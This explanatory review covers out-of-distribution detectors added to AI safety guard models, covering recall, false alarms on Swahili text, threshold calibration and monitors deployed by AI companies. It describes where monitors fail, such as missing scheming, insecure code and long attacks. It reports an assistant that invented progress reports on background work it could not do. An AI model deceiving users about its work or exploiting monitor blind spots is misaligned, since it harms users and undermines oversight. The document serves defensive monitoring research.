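In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard with 32 billion parameters and no detector. Feng and colleagues conclude that OOD detection helped more than making the guard 20 times larger. However, the small guard was better than the large one at detecting scheming even without a detector (35.8% against 24.8%), and adding both detectors still left it worse at detecting controlling behaviour and sycophancy.

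Recall with both detectors also rose with size in the Qwen family, reaching 43.5% at 32 billion parameters. In the Gemma family, it rose from 34.8% at 2 billion parameters to 45.7% at 9 billion, then fell to 40.8% at 27 billion, where the detectors improved on the guard by only 0.4 points. The team suspects, perhaps rightly, that the training settings, which were the same for every size, didn't suit the largest model. Two families of three models each are limited evidence for a scaling trend.

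Developers can also train the guard on more kinds of harm. The team trained Gemma 2 9B guards on the original data plus six of the seven failures, then tested each guard on the failure it hadn't seen. Recall on the held-out failure averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve deception about tools.

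To allow for such similarities, Feng and colleagues trained other guards on one extra failure each and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. This raised average recall on the held-out failures to 47.0%. They conclude that variety in the training data helps with only some failures. Their comparison probably understates the value of variety, because six guards have six chances to raise a false alarm, compared with one for a single guard. But recall on insecure code, the hardest case, was still only 1.9%.

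### Safe but unfamiliar conversations

The main results measure false alarms only on familiar conversations. To test how often safe but unfamiliar text is flagged, the team machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the rate to 10.9%, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%. The guard's result doesn't show that it can tell safe Swahili from unsafe Swahili, because a guard that rated everything in Swahili as safe would get the same result.

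When the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference set, the Mahalanobis version flagged only 7.6% of the Swahili test conversations, and its average recall stayed at 44.8%. Twenty examples can have such a large effect because they raise the variance in the direction that separates Swahili conversations from the rest, and the squared distance is divided by that variance. Suppose the reference set has 40,000 conversations, and Swahili ones lie 10 units from its mean in a direction where the variance is 0.01. The squared distance in that direction is 10²/0.01 = 10,000. Adding 20 Swahili conversations, a share of 0.0005, raises the variance to about 0.01 + 0.0005 × 10² = 0.06, and the squared distance falls to about 1,700. In general, if new examples make up a share p of the reference set, the squared distance of their centre along that direction can't exceed about 1/p.

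The same change also makes harmful Swahili look more familiar. None of the unsafe test sets was in Swahili, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the change made the monitor worse at protecting Swahili speakers.

The repair also requires someone to notice the new kind of traffic, check that it is safe and collect examples. Until then, nearly every Swahili conversation triggers an alarm. This is manageable for novelty that recurs, such as a new language or a popular new use, but much harder when the novelty is varied. Reviewers may need only 20 examples if 20,000 unfamiliar conversations are all in one language, but to collect 20 of each kind when there are 1,000 kinds with 20 conversations each, they must review all 20,000. The repair therefore can't prevent false alarms on unanticipated novelty, and it does little for requests that occur only once.

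Ordinary rewording, a less extreme change than a new language, can also trigger a detector. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that decide whether a request falls within a service's scope. In one test, the service handled 38 types of banking request, and the detector was supposed to reject 39 other types. A Mahalanobis detector rejected only 18% of the requests of those other types, but it rejected essentially all of the legitimate requests after a language model had paraphrased them without changing their meaning.

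### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a service has one million conversations, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are unsafe. A monitor with 45.7% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 457 of the unsafe conversations and 9,990 of the safe ones. Only 457 of its 10,447 alarms would be correct, a precision of about 4.4%.

If 2% of the safe conversations (19,980) are unfamiliar in the way that Swahili was, the monitor with both detectors flags 97.8% of them and 1% of the rest. This produces about 29,300 false alarms and lowers precision to about 1.5%. The table compares the versions of the monitor under these assumptions, using their average recall in the benchmark.

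| Monitor | Unsafe caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 388 | 9,790 | 3.8% |
| With perplexity | 431 | 11,970 | 3.5% |
| With Mahalanobis | 448 | 29,450 | 1.5% |
| With both | 457 | 29,330 | 1.5% |
| With Mahalanobis, after the repair | 448 | 11,310 | 3.8% |

Compared with the guard alone, the version with both detectors catches 69 more unsafe conversations and raises about 19,500 more false alarms, or 283 for each extra catch. Perplexity alone raises about 51 false alarms per extra catch, and the repaired Mahalanobis version about 25. An operator might accept any of these ratios for a catastrophic harm but not for bad dating advice. The figures in practice also depend on which harms occur, since the average gives insecure code the same weight as jailbreaks.

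### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to score known safe text and choose a high percentile of the scores. *AdaptiveGuard* used the 99th percentile of the scores on its own training prompts, so about 1% of ordinary prompts should have exceeded it. Its reported precision and recall imply about 33 false alarms on 954 new ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. Text used to fit a detector tends to get lower scores than new text of the same kind, so operators should set thresholds on examples that the detector hasn't seen.

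Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether adding sample threats helps when choosing a monitor's threshold. They used 24 image monitors that had to catch a classifier's mistakes, whether or not the images were unfamiliar, and paired each with nine threats, such as new classes and blurred images. Thresholds worked best when the researchers chose them using the threat the monitor would later face. Without that knowledge, ordinary images alone worked at least as well as ordinary images plus the eight other threats. Known jailbreaks may similarly be a poor guide for setting a threshold to catch new ones.

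They recommend choosing the threshold with the highest geometric mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of acceptable cases that the monitor passes. This measure doesn't account for how rare failures are. A monitor with 80% recall and 80% specificity has a geometric mean of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one with 45.7% recall and 99% specificity. But if 1,000 in a million conversations were unsafe, the first monitor would raise almost 200,000 false alarms, and its precision would be 0.4%, compared with 4.4% for the second.

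Thresholds can also fail when the traffic changes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal features, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on short prompts and on very long ones that were mostly harmless code. One probe that added up the highest values found anywhere in a prompt wrongly flagged 1.1% of short coding prompts and 82.1% of long ones, the same length problem that affects maximum surprise. Another probe, which averaged over the whole prompt, flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts but missed 99.1% of the long attacks.

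### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration, which earlier provided p-values for individual responses, can also set a fixed threshold. The operator scores M safe examples that played no part in building the detector and sets the threshold τ at their (1 − ε) quantile. As Li, Wang and colleagues state it, the chance of wrongly rejecting a new safe input x is then

P(S(x) > τ) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

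With ε = 0.01 and M = 999, the bound is 1.1%. It holds for any score, however poor, and doesn't require the scores to follow a particular distribution.

The bound requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration examples and new safe inputs carries no information. Changing traffic breaks this assumption. The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so with 999 examples, the true false positive rate for a particular threshold could easily be 0.3 percentage points above or below 1%.

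Even when the bound holds overall, it can fail for particular groups of users. Suppose 100 of 10,000 safe conversations are in Swahili, both in calibration and in use. A monitor that flags 98 of the Swahili conversations and two of the other 9,900 has an overall false positive rate of 1%, which meets the target, but Swahili speakers can hardly use the service.

The bound also does not guarantee that the monitor catches anything. In one of Li, Wang and colleagues' tests, newsgroup posts were in-distribution and sentence pairs from a reasoning test were OOD. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84, yet at the calibrated threshold it rejected none of the OOD texts. The sentence pairs scored higher than most newsgroup posts but not higher than the most unusual posts, which set the threshold. Adversaries may make unsafe text look familiar, and the bound does not protect against that.

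*SCOPE* adds a test of whether a stream of traffic produces more flags than the calibrated rate allows. The test starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after every input. If r is the calibrated rate and p₁ is a higher rate chosen in advance, the factor is p₁/r for a flagged input and (1 − p₁)/(1 − r) for an unflagged one. With r = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.10, these factors are 10 and about 0.91. Two flags in the first ten inputs bring the evidence to at least 46. If the second flag comes at the 20th input, the evidence reaches about 18.

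As long as the true flag rate is no higher than r, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the operator checks. The method is meant to confirm that a detector reacts to a given kind of OOD traffic. An operator could also use the calculation as a drift alarm. If the evidence reaches 20, this shows that either the threshold no longer gives the false positive rate it was set for or more unsafe traffic is arriving, but not which. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the method only on shuffled, prerecorded streams and point out that real traffic may change over time or in response to the detector's decisions.

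### Updating a guard from flagged prompts

Developers working on a customer service assistant for a toll road operator built *AdaptiveGuard*, which uses OOD flags to determine when a small guard model (137 million parameters) needs more training. When a prompt's Mahalanobis distance exceeds the threshold, the system updates the guard on that prompt with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

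The detector found 95.5% of jailbreaks of ten types, after training on data that included jailbreaks from another collection. The researchers then updated the guard on flagged prompts one at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, under the same procedure. When one copy of the guard was trained on all ten types in sequence, it detected every held-out jailbreak of each type after training on that type.

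However, these updates used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, and the guard learned to label them unsafe. The experiment left out safe but unfamiliar prompts, which would probably outnumber jailbreaks in real traffic. If the system had also labelled flagged Swahili conversations unsafe, a few updates might have taught the guard to block Swahili.

The team checked whether the updates harmed performance on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. The updated guard had an F1 score of about 0.85, but a guard that labelled every prompt unsafe would score 0.80 for the unsafe class. The paper reports almost exactly 0.80 for updates that changed all the guard's parameters. A false positive rate on safe prompts would have been more informative. An operator who adopts this method should have a person or a reliable model label each flagged prompt before the guard learns from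 it.

### Responding to a flag

The same flag can be acceptable or useless depending on what happens next.

| Response | Effect of a false alarm | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | The user loses legitimate help | Very few false alarms |
| Run a stronger check | Extra cost and delay | A check that can recognise the new harm |
| Send to human review | Wasted staff time and less privacy | Enough reviewers, and time to act |
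| Add to training data | Better coverage if the label is right, a new error if it is wrong | Reliable labels |

OOD scores are least suited to blocking. In the million-conversation example, the monitor with both detectors would refuse about 2.9% of safe conversations, mostly because they were unfamiliar. That rate may be acceptable for a narrow service but not for a general assistant. Human review avoids these refusals, but at two minutes per conversation, reviewing the 29,800 flags would take almost 1,000 hours. Review also comes too late to stop a harmful answer unless the system makes the user wait.

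A stronger automatic check is more practical. If it caught 90% of the unsafe conversations it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, 411 true alarms and about 293 false ones would remain, and precision would rise from 1.5% to 58%. The check can't recover anything that the first stage missed. It also needs information that the guard lacks. If the operator sends unfamiliar conversations back to a guard with the same training data, that guard will probably classify the cases that the OOD detector added as safe. A general language model given the written policy, like the judge in *TrajGuard*, is a better choice.

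Adding flagged text to the data has the most lasting benefit. An operator can add safe conversations to the reference set, as was done with the Swahili examples, and use unsafe ones as labelled examples for the guard. If there are too many flags to review individually, the operator can review a random sample.

### Signals in deployed monitors

The monitors that AI companies described in 2026 mostly look for signs of harm rather than unfamiliarity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe trained on labelled exchanges scores the model's internal features as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a separate guard model also scores the exchange, and the system adds the two scores with nearly equal weights.

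The company ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it act on its decisions. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the guard model checked. At a 1% false positive rate, the level used for MOOD, the system would refuse at least 20 times as many exchanges. Many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage because each one only triggers a second check.

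Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the guard model were more independent than those of two guard models, which helps explain why the combination worked well. Similarly, in MOOD, five guards trained on the same data produced highly correlated scores, and using the highest of the five lowered average recall from 38.8% to 37.1%. A second signal is most useful when it fails on different conversations from the first. An OOD score can do this, but so can a supervised probe.

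Google DeepMind has also deployed supervised probes to detect misuse of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues handled unfamiliar traffic by redesigning the probes and training them on more varied data, without adding an OOD detector. When choosing thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks because attacks are rare.

They also tested a system with two thresholds, in which a language model judged only the prompts whose probe scores fell between them. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. This is close to the idea behind MSP, since low confidence triggers a further check. It has the same weakness, because when the probe is confidently wrong about a new attack, the prompt is not sent to the language model.

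OpenAI's published methods rely more on language models as judges. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the company uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its internal coding agents after each session. The monitor reads the agents' reasoning and tool use, looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

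*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method for finding failures that nobody has anticipated. Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, judge whether the assistant caused it, and group the problems they find. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour.

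In one failure found this way, an assistant kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports. This resembles the missing-tool deception that MOOD's monitors almost always missed. The language was ordinary, so an unfamiliarity score had little to detect, but the user's frustration revealed the problem. The method should work less well when users are pleased with a harmful answer, as with sycophancy or a request for dangerous instructions. It also finds problems only after they have affected someone.

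OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.
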